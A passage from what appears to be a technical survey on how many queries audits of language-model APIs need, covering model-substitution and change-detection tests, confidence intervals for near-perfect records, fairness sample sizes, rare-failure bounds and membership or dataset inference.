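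4. If the endpoint serves the genuine model, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from this.

With the n ranks sorted from lowest to highest as r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎, the test statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)².

Each term compares a rank with the value it would have if the ranks were evenly spaced. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value for ω² is below 0.05.

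Zhu and colleagues chose log-rank after comparing five ways of scoring a response over 500 trials. Ranking within each prompt also matters, because some prompts lead to more predictable responses than others, and this doesn't affect a response's rank among replies to the same prompt. They also tried a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores without separating them by prompt. This pooled test was much worse at detecting most quantized models, probably because the differences between prompts hid the differences between models.

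To measure power, Zhu and colleagues fixed the budget at 100 calls and varied the share of responses that came from a substitute, from none to all. They summarised each test by its average power over these shares:

| Substitute | Rank test | Hamming test | Pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
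| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

If a test had no power below some share of substituted responses and full power above it, its average power would be roughly one minus that share. By this estimate, the rank test begins to work when about 36% of responses come from the 4-bit Llama model, or about 61% from the 4-bit Gemma model. Real power curves rise gradually, so these are rough midpoints. Against 8-bit Mistral and Gemma, the test averaged 0.049, which is what a test with no power would score. Hidden instructions that remove a model's safety limits were far easier to detect, with averages between 0.86 and 0.90, or midpoints between 10% and 14% of responses.

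Zhu and colleagues show theoretically that the number of calls needed is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the distribution of the ranks and an even spread. When only a fraction ε of the responses come from the substitute, that distance is multiplied by ε, so the number of calls grows in proportion to 1/ε². If 100 calls are about enough when 36% of the responses come from the substitute, an auditor would need roughly 1,300 to detect the same substitute at 10%.

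In *API-TAIL* (2026), TokenRhythm Technologies later ran adapted versions of the rank test and the Hamming test against 10% dilution, with 200 requests per audit. Both tests had zero power once the thresholds were high enough to pass honest providers with various settings. On the same two sets of short responses, a test that counts tells had power of 0.33 and 0.89. Because 200 queries were often enough with this scoring method, the experiment supports the argument for small query sets, even though two of the best-known small-query methods failed.

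### Prompts that sit between two answers

An auditor can also look for better prompts. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues ask for random numbers or strings. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for which prompts to choose. Its method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), tests whether the model behind an endpoint has changed since the auditor first sampled it.

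A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If the logit of token i is zᵢ, the model picks that token with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. At a very low temperature, the model almost always picks the token with the highest logit. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, so that the answer varies even at the lowest temperature.

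Suppose two tokens tie, and a small change to the model raises one logit by 0.03. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.7%, which would take tens of thousands of queries to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 95%, and a handful of queries is enough.

Chauvin and colleagues' theorem makes this general. Let vᵢ be the rate at which logit i moves as the model's weights change in a given direction. Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can then be written as

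SNR² = Var(v)/τ²,

where Var(v) is the variance of vᵢ when tokens have probabilities pᵢ. If one token has the highest logit, its probability approaches 1 as the temperature falls. The variance then shrinks exponentially, faster than τ², and the ratio goes to zero. If two tokens tie, each keeps a probability of one half and the variance stays at (v₁ − v₂)²/4. Dividing by τ² sends the ratio to infinity, unless the change happens to move both logits equally. For a small weight change of size c, the best possible test needs about

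n ≈ (z₁₋α + z₁₋δ)² / (c² · SNR²)

queries. This is the earlier planning rule with c · SNR in place of Δ/σ, so a high enough SNR makes even a tiny change cheap to detect. The formula is an approximation for large samples and does not mean that a single query would do.

Chauvin and colleagues found many tied logits, although in theory two logits should almost never be exactly equal. They attribute the ties to rounding and to small variations between runs of the same model.

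To find border inputs, the auditor sends very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps any prompt that gets more than one answer. If a fraction f of prompts are border inputs with two equally likely answers, and the auditor moves on as soon as two answers differ, finding one takes 4/f queries on average with at most two queries per prompt. Allowing a third query per prompt lowers that average by only 2/3 of a query. Allowing a fourth raises the average by about 14% when border inputs are rare, and lowers it only if more than three quarters of prompts are border inputs.

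After the search, the auditor records 50 reference responses for each of five border inputs. Every later check sends those five inputs three times each, for a total of 15 queries.

The simplest decision rule reports a change whenever a token appears in one sample but not in the other. Three draws from two equally likely tokens miss one of them a quarter of the time, so with three draws on each of five inputs, this rule would report a change in about 76% of checks on an unchanged endpoint. Keeping false alarms below 5% would take eight draws per input, or 40 queries.

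In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead measured how far the token frequencies had moved on each input and averaged this over the five inputs. In an ideal case, 15 queries, three per input, can be enough. If a change breaks all five ties, the endpoint returns the same token all three times for each input. An unchanged endpoint does this in about one check in a thousand. The result is less clear if some of the ties survive the change.

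Chauvin and colleagues compared methods on nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which they altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. B3IT gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 90% of the time, and 87% of the time when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best earlier black-box method, the Hamming test at temperature zero, reached 61% for about the same money and 88% for $67 a year. The claim that B3IT costs a thirtieth as much as earlier black-box methods is based on this comparison.

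A 90% chance of scoring a changed model higher is different from a false-alarm rate, which must be very low for hourly monitoring. At a rate of 1% per check, an auditor would get about 88 false alarms over the 8,760 hours in a year.

Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% after 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. Including endpoints that reason before answering raised this to 78%. The method could not monitor the rest without a longer search or a higher temperature.

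A separate trial monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger one. A change counted only if the measured distance stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. At 15 queries a day, detecting each change took about 120 queries.

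### Five tuned queries

The lowest count, five queries, comes from a different problem. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a developer trained a text classifier on text that a language model wrote. The auditor first trains up to 100 reference classifiers, half on real text only and half on data that include synthetic text. A small neural network then learns to tell the two groups apart from their outputs on five queries. Training adjusts both the queries and the network to find the five inputs that best separate the two groups.

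With five tuned queries, the audit was right 98.9% of the time when the developer had used only synthetic text from a single language model, 96.2% when the developer had mixed it with real text, and 89.2% when the synthetic part came from several language models. Guessing would be right half the time. In one spam-detection task, 20 reference classifiers were enough for a perfect score.

However, this is not a black-box audit, because it requires access to the inside of the model. The tuned queries are embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses internally to represent text, and the auditor has to feed them directly into the target.

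In Wu and colleagues' black-box version, the auditor queries the target with ordinary synthetic texts, averages its confidence in the correct labels, and compares the average with a threshold set from 20 reference classifiers. The method was right 86.8% of the time with 200 queries. In one spam-detection setting with mixed training data, accuracy rose from 62.4% with 10 queries to 92.4% with 200, and results varied much less between runs.

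In one setting, ten black-box queries did nearly as well as 200. When the developer had used only synthetic text for spam detection, the auditor could send real messages and measure the target model's uncertainty about them. This audit was 89.2% accurate with ten messages and 92.0% accurate with 200. But when the developer had mixed real and synthetic data, auditing with real texts was only 67.5% accurate across all three tasks, even with 200 queries.

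### What the preparation costs

In all of these audits, the auditor sends fewer queries to the target by doing more work beforehand.

| Audit | Queries to the target | Preparation | Looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming test | 250 | 250 genuine responses, plus extra draws or shuffling for the p-value | Changes in token frequencies |
| Rank test | 100 | 10,000 responses from a local copy | Shifts in how predictable responses are |
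| B3IT | 15 per check | A search, usually under 1,500 queries, and 250 reference queries | Any change since the first sample |
| Tuned queries | 5, with internal access | 100 trained classifiers | Synthetic training data |
| Synthetic texts | 200 | 20 trained classifiers | Synthetic training data |

Doing this preparation to save queries is often worthwhile. Training 100 of Wu and colleagues' small classifiers costs between $6.70 and $9.10, and running an open-weight model locally doesn't count against a limit on calls to the endpoint. The preparation also becomes more worthwhile each time the auditor reuses it.

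B3IT is the exception, since its preparation consists of queries to the same endpoint. If the search takes 1,500 queries, the first check takes 1,765 in total, and the average per check falls below the Hamming test's 250 only at the eighth check. The queries are very short, and the whole preparation costs less than half a cent per endpoint, so the count matters mainly when a provider limits calls. The method cannot detect a model swap made before the audit began, because the reference sample would come from the substitute. Border inputs also carry over poorly from one model to another, so the auditor has to search again after every change.

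Extra preparation can replace only some of the queries. When Gao and colleagues increased the genuine sample from 250 to 10,000 responses but kept the endpoint's sample at 250, the power of the Hamming test rose only slightly.

Specially chosen prompts have another weakness. Zhu and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual queries and send only those to the genuine model, so they use real conversations with ChatGPT as prompts. They have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. B3IT's queries would be easy to spot because it repeatedly sends the same few very short prompts.

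A method tuned to one kind of deviation can also react strongly to something harmless. Zhu and colleagues found that the Hamming test rejected a Mistral model served through Hugging Face in every trial, while the rank test rejected it in 19%. The endpoint was omitting the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. Once they restored the space, the Hamming test rejected in 21% of trials. B3IT may have the same problem when a provider updates its hardware or software, because Chauvin and colleagues designed it to detect any change, however small. Fifteen queries may be enough to show that something has changed, but the auditor would need a different test to find out whether the change breaks a rule.

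## The case that hundreds or thousands of queries are needed

Fifteen queries can show that an endpoint has changed, because any change in the answers counts as evidence and the auditor can pick the prompts that react most. When a rule limits how often a model does something in ordinary use, the prompts have to represent ordinary use, because sending only the most revealing ones would measure a different rate. If the true rate is p, no unbiased estimate of it from n independent yes/no responses in ordinary use can have a variance below p(1 − p)/n.

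The number of queries an audit needs depends on how far the model is from the limit. Suppose a rule allows violations in 1% of responses, and an auditor sends five queries and fails any model that gives a bad response. This audit wrongly fails a model exactly at the limit just under 5% of the time. It has a 97% chance of failing a model that breaks the rule in half its responses, but only a 10% chance of failing one that breaks it in 2%. To catch the 2% model 90% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, the auditor needs about 1,200 queries.

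Better sampling reduces the number of queries needed, but not by much. Suppose the auditor can sort prompts into two equally common types, and the model breaks the rule on 1% of one type and 9% of the other. Sending equal numbers of both, instead of drawing prompts at random, lowers the variance of the estimated rate by about 3%. Sending three quarters of the queries to the riskier type, and reweighting the answers to correct for this, lowers the variance by 22% compared with random sampling. That cuts the number of queries needed by about a fifth, but the auditor has to know in advance which type is riskier.

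### Intervals for a near-perfect record

After an audit, the auditor usually reports an interval around the observed rate p̂. The most common 95% interval, the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The Wald interval, a standard confidence interval for a success rate, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this approximation works in small samples. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, were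 also too narrow.

The Wald interval is less reliable at the low violation rates that auditors often care about than it is on average across all success rates. If a model breaks a rule in 2% of its responses, 100 queries produce no violations 13% of the time, and the interval then runs from zero to zero. The interval contains the true rate in about 87% of such audits, and nearly all of the errors make the model look safer than it is.

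Two older methods avoid this. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed fraction p̂, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and contains every p that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a result as low or lower. If all n responses pass, the lower limit is n/(n + 1.96²) for Wilson and 0.025^(1/n) for Clopper–Pearson.

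| Method | 20 passes out of 20 | 19 out of 20 | 200 out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100% to 100% | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 98.1% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.2% to 100% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 98.2% to 100% |

After 20 passes out of 20, a failure rate of 16% is still plausible. An auditor who only needs an upper limit on the failure rate can use the one-sided formula behind the rule of three, which gives 13.9%. A better interval keeps the auditor from mistaking a short run of passes for certainty, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries an audit needs.

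For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. They find Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary. They do not give an exact sample size above which the Wald interval is safe, despite the "few hundred" in their title, because that threshold depends too much on context.

### When questions are related

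All of these intervals assume that the responses are independent. Audits often break this assumption by asking about the same scenario in several wordings. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for questions that belong to the same cluster:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ).

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, yᵢ is the score on question i and ȳ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If each cluster has m questions and any two scores within it have correlation ρ, the variance is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent questions.

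Suppose an auditor writes 50 scenarios in 20 wordings each, for 1,000 queries, and the correlation ρ between responses within a scenario is 0.3. The variance is 6.7 times as large as with 1,000 independent queries, so the audit is only as precise as one with about 150 independent queries. To improve precision much further, the auditor needs more scenarios rather than more wordings, because 50 scenarios with this correlation can never give more precision than 50/0.3, or about 167, independent queries.

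In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the clustered formula still gave intervals that were too narrow when samples were small. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

These mistakes appear common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. The true standard error is then 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one. Achieving the reported precision would take roughly three to six times as many queries, assuming the missing error shrinks at all as queries are added.

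### Ranking models

Some audits compare several models, for example to decide which one to buy. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) measured how many questions such a comparison needs. The study tested five open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared in its published wording and two rewordings.

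They ranked the five models by their scores on the new wordings, then drew 2,000 random subsets of the 200 questions at each of several sizes. For each subset, they counted how many of the ten pairs of models came out in the same order as with all 200 questions, and checked whether the full ranking was the same.

| Questions | GSM8K, pairs | GSM8K, full ranking | ARC, pairs | ARC, full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
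| 25 | 92% | 39% | 78% | 15% |
| 50 | 95% | 50% | 86% | 25% |
| 100 | 97% | 62% | 94% | 49% |
| 150 | 98% | 73% | 97% | 67% |

With 100 GSM8K questions (200 queries per model), an audit orders 97% of pairs correctly but recovers the full ranking only 62% of the time. This is mainly because OLMo-2-7B (70.5%) and Qwen2.5-7B (71.5%) scored one point apart, while all other neighbours in the ranking were at least seven points apart. Swapping those two models makes the full ranking wrong but leaves nine of the ten pairs correct.

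Under the standard sample-size formula, showing that a 71.5% model is better than a 70.5% model requires about 43,000 independent questions per model, with 90% power and a two-sided 5% test. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions. Asking both models the same questions reduces the number needed because differences in difficulty partly cancel out, but a correlation of 0.5 between their scores would only halve it. An auditor who cares only about the ranking on GSM8K itself can ask all 1,319 questions and have no sampling error from the choice of questions.

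The percentages in the table probably overstate how well the subsets reproduce the true ranking. Opoku and Banahene compared each subset with the 200-question ranking, which is itself uncertain, and a 100-question subset contains half of the questions used to produce that ranking.

### How the choice of test moves the limit

Opoku and Banahene had a language model draft new wordings of published questions to check whether the tested models do better on the published wording, which they may have seen in training. In simulations based on their results, they planted a ten-percentage-point advantage for the published wording and counted how often an audit detected it. On GSM8K, the detection rate was 0% with 100 questions and 95% with 200.

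Most of that jump comes from a rule they set themselves. In a simulated benchmark of 1,000 questions, few of which showed any difference between wordings, a 95% Wald interval from 50 questions contained the true value only 91.3% of the time, compared with 94.7% for 200 questions. They therefore required audits with fewer than 200 questions to use an interval that is valid for any distribution of scores. Its half-width is √(2 ln(2/α)/n), which is 27 percentage points at n = 100, far too wide to detect a ten-point advantage.

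They also tried an exact randomization test, which shuffles the labels marking which wording of each question was published. It detected the same ten-point advantage in 43% of audits with 50 questions, 77% with 100 and 97% with 200. The failure at 100 questions therefore came from the conservative interval, not from a lack of information. Even the better test missed the advantage in most audits with 50 questions, or 150 queries. It also cannot distinguish an advantage caused by prior exposure from one caused by new wordings that happen to be slightly harder.

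### Gaps between groups

Fairness audits need more queries because they compare two estimated rates. If the model selects a fraction p₁ of one group and p₂ of another, and the auditor samples n₁ and n₂ members independently, the variance of the estimated gap is

p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂.

The smaller group usually contributes most of the variance in the estimated gap between two groups' selection rates. Suppose a model selects 50% of the majority and 40% of a minority that makes up 5% of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people contains about 950 from the majority and 50 from the minority. The majority contributes 0.00026 to the variance and the minority contributes 0.0048, or 95% of the total. The standard error is 7.1 percentage points, so a two-sided test at the 5% level detects the ten-point gap only 29% of the time. Even an unlimited number of extra majority queries would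 lower the standard error only to 6.9 points.

If the auditor takes 500 people from each group instead, the standard error falls to 3.1 points and power rises to 89%. Reaching the same precision with random sampling would take about 5,200 queries.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, derive the best way to divide the queries. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the scores in the two groups, τ the true gap and U the largest gap that the rule tolerates. Each group's share of the queries should be proportional to its standard deviation, and the total is then

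n = ((z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋δ)(σ₁ + σ₂)/(τ − U))².

They apply this to a model that predicts whether people in a US survey earn more than $50,000, and compare white people with Black or African American people, who make up 7% of the records. These are the required sample sizes for 80% power with a 5% test and no tolerated gap:

| Rate compared between the groups | Gap in percentage points | Queries |
|---|---|---|
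| People the model predicts to be high earners | 9 | 855 |
| Actual high earners whom the model identifies | 11 | 1,379 |
| "High earner" predictions that are correct | 6 | 4,364 |
| Actual low earners whom the model identifies | 3 | 6,540 |
| "Low earner" predictions that are correct | 0.3 | 846,671 |

Detecting the gap in the second row takes more queries than in the first, even though the gap is larger, because only queries about high earners can be used to measure how well the model identifies them. The last figure is high mainly because the gap is only 0.3 points, a difference few auditors would want to detect.

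The figure of 855 queries applies when about half of the people come from the smaller group. With random sampling, the auditor would need about 3,200. The auditor also needs more queries if the rule tolerates some gap, because they then have to show that the real gap is larger than that. If the rule allowed a gap of five points, showing that the same nine-point gap exceeds the limit would take about 4,000 queries, even with the best division between groups.

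An auditor of a language model can sometimes avoid many of these queries by writing the inputs. Sending the same CV under different names gives groups of equal size and cancels out differences between CVs. This tests whether a name alone changes the outcome, but measuring how a model's error rates differ between the groups it actually serves requires real people's records and the correct answers for them.

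### Rare failures

At a violation rate of one in 10,000, a service that handles a million requests a day would produce about 100 violations daily. To show that the rate is no higher than this, an auditor needs 29,956 responses with no violations for 95% confidence, or 46,050 for 99% confidence, by the exact formula behind the rule of three.

An audit of this size also fails many good models if it tolerates no violations. A model with a true violation rate of one in 100,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of producing at least one violation in 30,000 responses. If the auditor instead collects about 47,400 responses and allows one violation, the confidence stays at 95% and this model passes 92% of the time.

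A person or an AI judge also has to grade all those responses. If an AI judge wrongly flags one clean response in 1,000, it will produce about 30 false flags in 30,000 responses, which a person can check. Missed violations are harder to deal with. If the judge catches only 80% of violations, the auditor needs about 37,400 responses without a flag. Measuring that catch rate requires testing the judge on responses whose correct grades are already known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* credits Feng and colleagues (2026) with a method for calibrating an imperfect judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a tolerance.

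An auditor can reach the same bound with far fewer queries by assuming where violations occur. Suppose they occur only on medical questions, which make up 1% of requests. An overall rate of one in 10,000 then corresponds to one in 100 medical questions, so 299 medical questions answered without a violation are enough. But the bound holds only if the other 99% of requests never lead to a violation, and the audit has not tested any of them.

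Another approach is to score every response by how close it came to a violation and extrapolate from the highest scores. This uses more information than a yes/no grade, but it assumes that the scores follow the same pattern beyond the range the auditor has seen. If the model fails abruptly, for instance only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, ordinary responses may give no warning.

### Pooling faint traces of training data

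Dataset inference needs a large sample because the auditor is looking for a signal too weak to decide anything about a single record. *LLM Dataset Inference* assigns the test to a trusted third party with more access to the model than the data owner has. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same basic procedure to models that generate sound and music.

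1. The auditor collects n records that the developer may have used in training and n records from the same source that the developer did not use.
2. Several membership inference attacks give each record a score for how familiar it seems to the model.
3. The auditor combines these scores into one membership score per record.
4. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, checks whether the suspect records score higher on average. The null hypothesis is that they do not, and the auditor rejects it if the p-value is at or below 0.01.

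The required n depends on how well the membership score separates the two sets. A common measure of this is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the scores in both sets are normally distributed with the same variance, the t-statistic averages about √n · Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an average p-value of 0.01, which is Proboszcz and colleagues' criterion, this gives

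n ≈ 10.8 / (Φ⁻¹(AUC))².

At this size, about 83% of audits would reach significance.

| AUC of the membership score | Suspect records needed |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | about 4,300 |
| 0.55 | about 690 |
| 0.60 | about 170 |
| 0.70 | about 40 |

As the AUC approaches 0.5, the required n goes to infinity. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) therefore lists better-than-chance attacks as a requirement of the method.

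Proboszcz and colleagues measured the smallest n for four audio models. The third column applies the formula above to their best single attack.

| Model | AUC of the best single attack | Records predicted by the formula | Records needed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANGO | 0.705 | about 37 | 20 |
| AudioLDM2 | 0.548 | about 740 | 300 |
| AudioGen | 0.553 | about 600 | 900 |
| FIGARO | 0.517 | about 6,100 | 300 |

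For TANGO and AudioLDM2, combining the attacks required roughly half as many records as the best single attack would need. Combining helped far more for FIGARO, but for AudioGen the combined test needed more records than the formula predicts. For both AudioGen and FIGARO, Proboszcz and colleagues simply added the attacks' scores, and weak attacks may have diluted the strongest one on AudioGen.

They attribute TANGO's low number to its small training set of 46,000 clips, which makes overfitting easier to see. They conclude that for most of the models, the test needs more samples than an individual artist is likely to have. The clips from AudioCaps, one of the main training sets, are ten seconds long, so 300 of them amount to 50 minutes of sound. An artist could cut an album into that many pieces, but pieces of the same song are not independent, so the test would overstate the strength of the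 evidence.

A data owner can strengthen the signal by altering text before publishing it. *LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) replaces some of the less predictable words with even less predictable synonyms, which a language model trained on the text should memorise more readily. In the paper's experiments, detecting a dataset at p < 0.05 typically took about 40 records without this watermark and six with it. Since the number of records needed falls with the square of the signal, the watermark made the signal roughly 2.6 times as strong.

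Six records is close to the smallest query set anyone proposes. However, German and colleagues tested models they had fine-tuned or trained further on the marked texts, where traces are likely to be stronger than after one pass through a huge training set. Their cut-off of 0.05 is also easier to reach than the 0.01 used in the audio experiments. The method also doesn't work for texts that were already public without a watermark.

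Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, get more information from each unmarked record by repeatedly feeding a model its own output. With a language model, the auditor supplies the start of a text, lets the model continue it, and moves the input window forward until it contains only generated words. If the text was in the training data, the output tends to stay close to the original for longer. The auditor adds measures of how the output drifts from the original to an existing membership attack.

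Łapacz and Pawlak compared the smallest number of records needed to reach p ≤ 0.01 with and without these measures, in 86 combinations of attacks and models. With the measures, the number fell in 61 combinations, stayed the same in 23 and rose slightly in two. Several combinations that had needed 300 to 500 records without the measures needed fewer than 150 with them.

The improvement depends on what the queries contain as well as how many are sent. Using the same number of calls on slightly altered copies of each record usually gave results no better than a single query. One attack on the language model Pythia-6.9B, for example, identified 18.4% of training texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Using altered copies lowered this to 10.2%, while feeding the model's output back in raised it to 24.3%. The model never trained on the altered copies, so averaging over them weakens the signal.

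Each feedback step calls the model again, so using fewer records does not necessarily reduce the number of queries. If the original attack needs one call per record, going from 500 records to 150 saves calls only when each record takes no more than two feedback steps. Łapacz and Pawlak ran some of their image experiments for 15 steps. With that many steps, 150 records would take 2,400 calls instead of 500, so the method is better suited to an owner with few records than to an auditor with a limited number of queries.

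## The case that the comparison data matters more than the number of queries

An audit's reference data can differ from the audited data for reasons unrelated to any violation. The auditor may have collected the genuine model's responses under different settings, or chosen "unseen" texts that are newer than the suspect ones. Extra queries let the auditor measure such a difference more precisely but don't reveal its cause, so they only make the auditor more certain of a wrong answer.

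### What a misplaced threshold does

Suppose a genuine model answers yes to 52% of an auditor's prompts, but the auditor's reference responses, collected under slightly different settings, put the rate at 50%. The auditor fails any endpoint that says yes significantly more often than that. The threshold is too low by b = 0.02, and an endpoint that serves the genuine model fails with probability

Φ(b√n/σ − z₁₋α),

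where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Without the bias, this would equal α for every n. With it, the rate climbs, because b stays the same while the standard error σ/√n shrinks. These are the false-alarm rates for σ = 0.5 and an intended rate of 5%:

| Queries | b = 0.01 | b = 0.02 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 7% | 12% |
| 100 | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 35% | 94% |
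| 10,000 | 64% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Now suppose the reference data overstate the genuine rate, so that the threshold is too high by b. A true difference of Δ then counts only as Δ − b, and the planning rule multiplies the required n by

(Δ/(Δ − b))².

When b is half of Δ, the audit needs four times as many queries. Detecting a difference of Δ = 0.1 with 90% power takes about 214 queries when b is zero and about 857 when b is 0.05. With b at 0.05, an auditor who sends only 214 queries catches the violation in 43% of audits. If b equals Δ, power stays at 5% for any n, and if b is larger, extra queries push power towards zero.

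An audit with a small query budget therefore suffers most from a threshold that is too high, because the auditor cannot run more queries to recover the lost power. A threshold that is too low hardly matters at 20 queries but ruins an audit with thousands. More queries could repair most of the harm that EMA's noisy calibration sets caused.

### Old texts against new ones

Researchers who study membership inference ran into a problem with their comparison data in 2024. To test whether an attack works, they need texts that were in a model's training data and texts that were not. Few developers release a held-out set, so researchers often took members from before the model's training cut-off date and non-members from after it. An attack could then score well just by telling old texts from new ones.

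Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" classifiers that never query a model and look only at the data, for instance at which words a text contains. On eight published benchmarks, these classifiers beat the best published attacks, which did have access to a model. Six of the comparisons were:

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
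|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier ones against March 2023 | Members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
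| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |

WikiMIA's members date from before 2017 and its non-members from after the start of 2023. Simply searching the texts for dates found 52.3% of the members. Even a one-month gap changed the vocabulary. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain terms such as "GPT-4". *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024) also reports strong shifts in six datasets that researchers assembled after the fact. *LLM Dataset Inference* reaches the same conclusion about Min-K%, an attack that scores a text by its least likely words.

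These results show only that the benchmarks can't be used to determine whether the attacks work. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran a fairer test on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a held-out part. When members and non-members came from the same sources, the AUC of five attacks stayed below 0.6 in almost all cases. Against the largest model, the best attack reached 0.558 on the Pile as a whole. Duan and colleagues attribute the weak signal partly to training on a huge dataset for only about one pass. Members and non-members also overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia texts appeared somewhere in the training data.

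By the earlier formula for pooled records, an AUC of 0.558 requires about 510 records. On another Wikipedia benchmark, the blind classifier distinguished old records from new ones with an AUC of 0.80. A membership score that detected the date equally well would reach significance with about 15 records, even if the developer had trained on none of them.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models, but only when the auditor tests many documents together. That supports large query sets, provided the comparison data is sound. Pooling n records strengthens any mismatch in the comparison data by a factor of √n, just as it strengthens the real signal.

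### What it would take to prove training use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, consider a data owner who wants to convince a judge that a developer trained on a particular text. The owner has to show that the test has a low false-alarm rate, meaning that it would rarely flag models trained on the same data without that text. An outsider cannot estimate this rate, because the training data are secret and retraining a large model costs too much.

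Auditors usually estimate a test's false-alarm rate by applying it to other texts the model has not seen and counting how many it flags. Zhang and colleagues show that this estimate can be far from the true rate, which is the share of models trained without the disputed text that the test would flag. Suppose half of all such models would have a low loss on the disputed text, while all of them would have a high loss on the other unseen texts. A test that flags low losses then has a true false-alarm rate of 50%, but the estimate is 0%.

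*LLM Dataset Inference* suggests comparing a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version differs from its drafts, and that publishing a text changes what other web pages say. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on reviews and Wikipedia, but on none of the books, would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because so many other pages mention that name.

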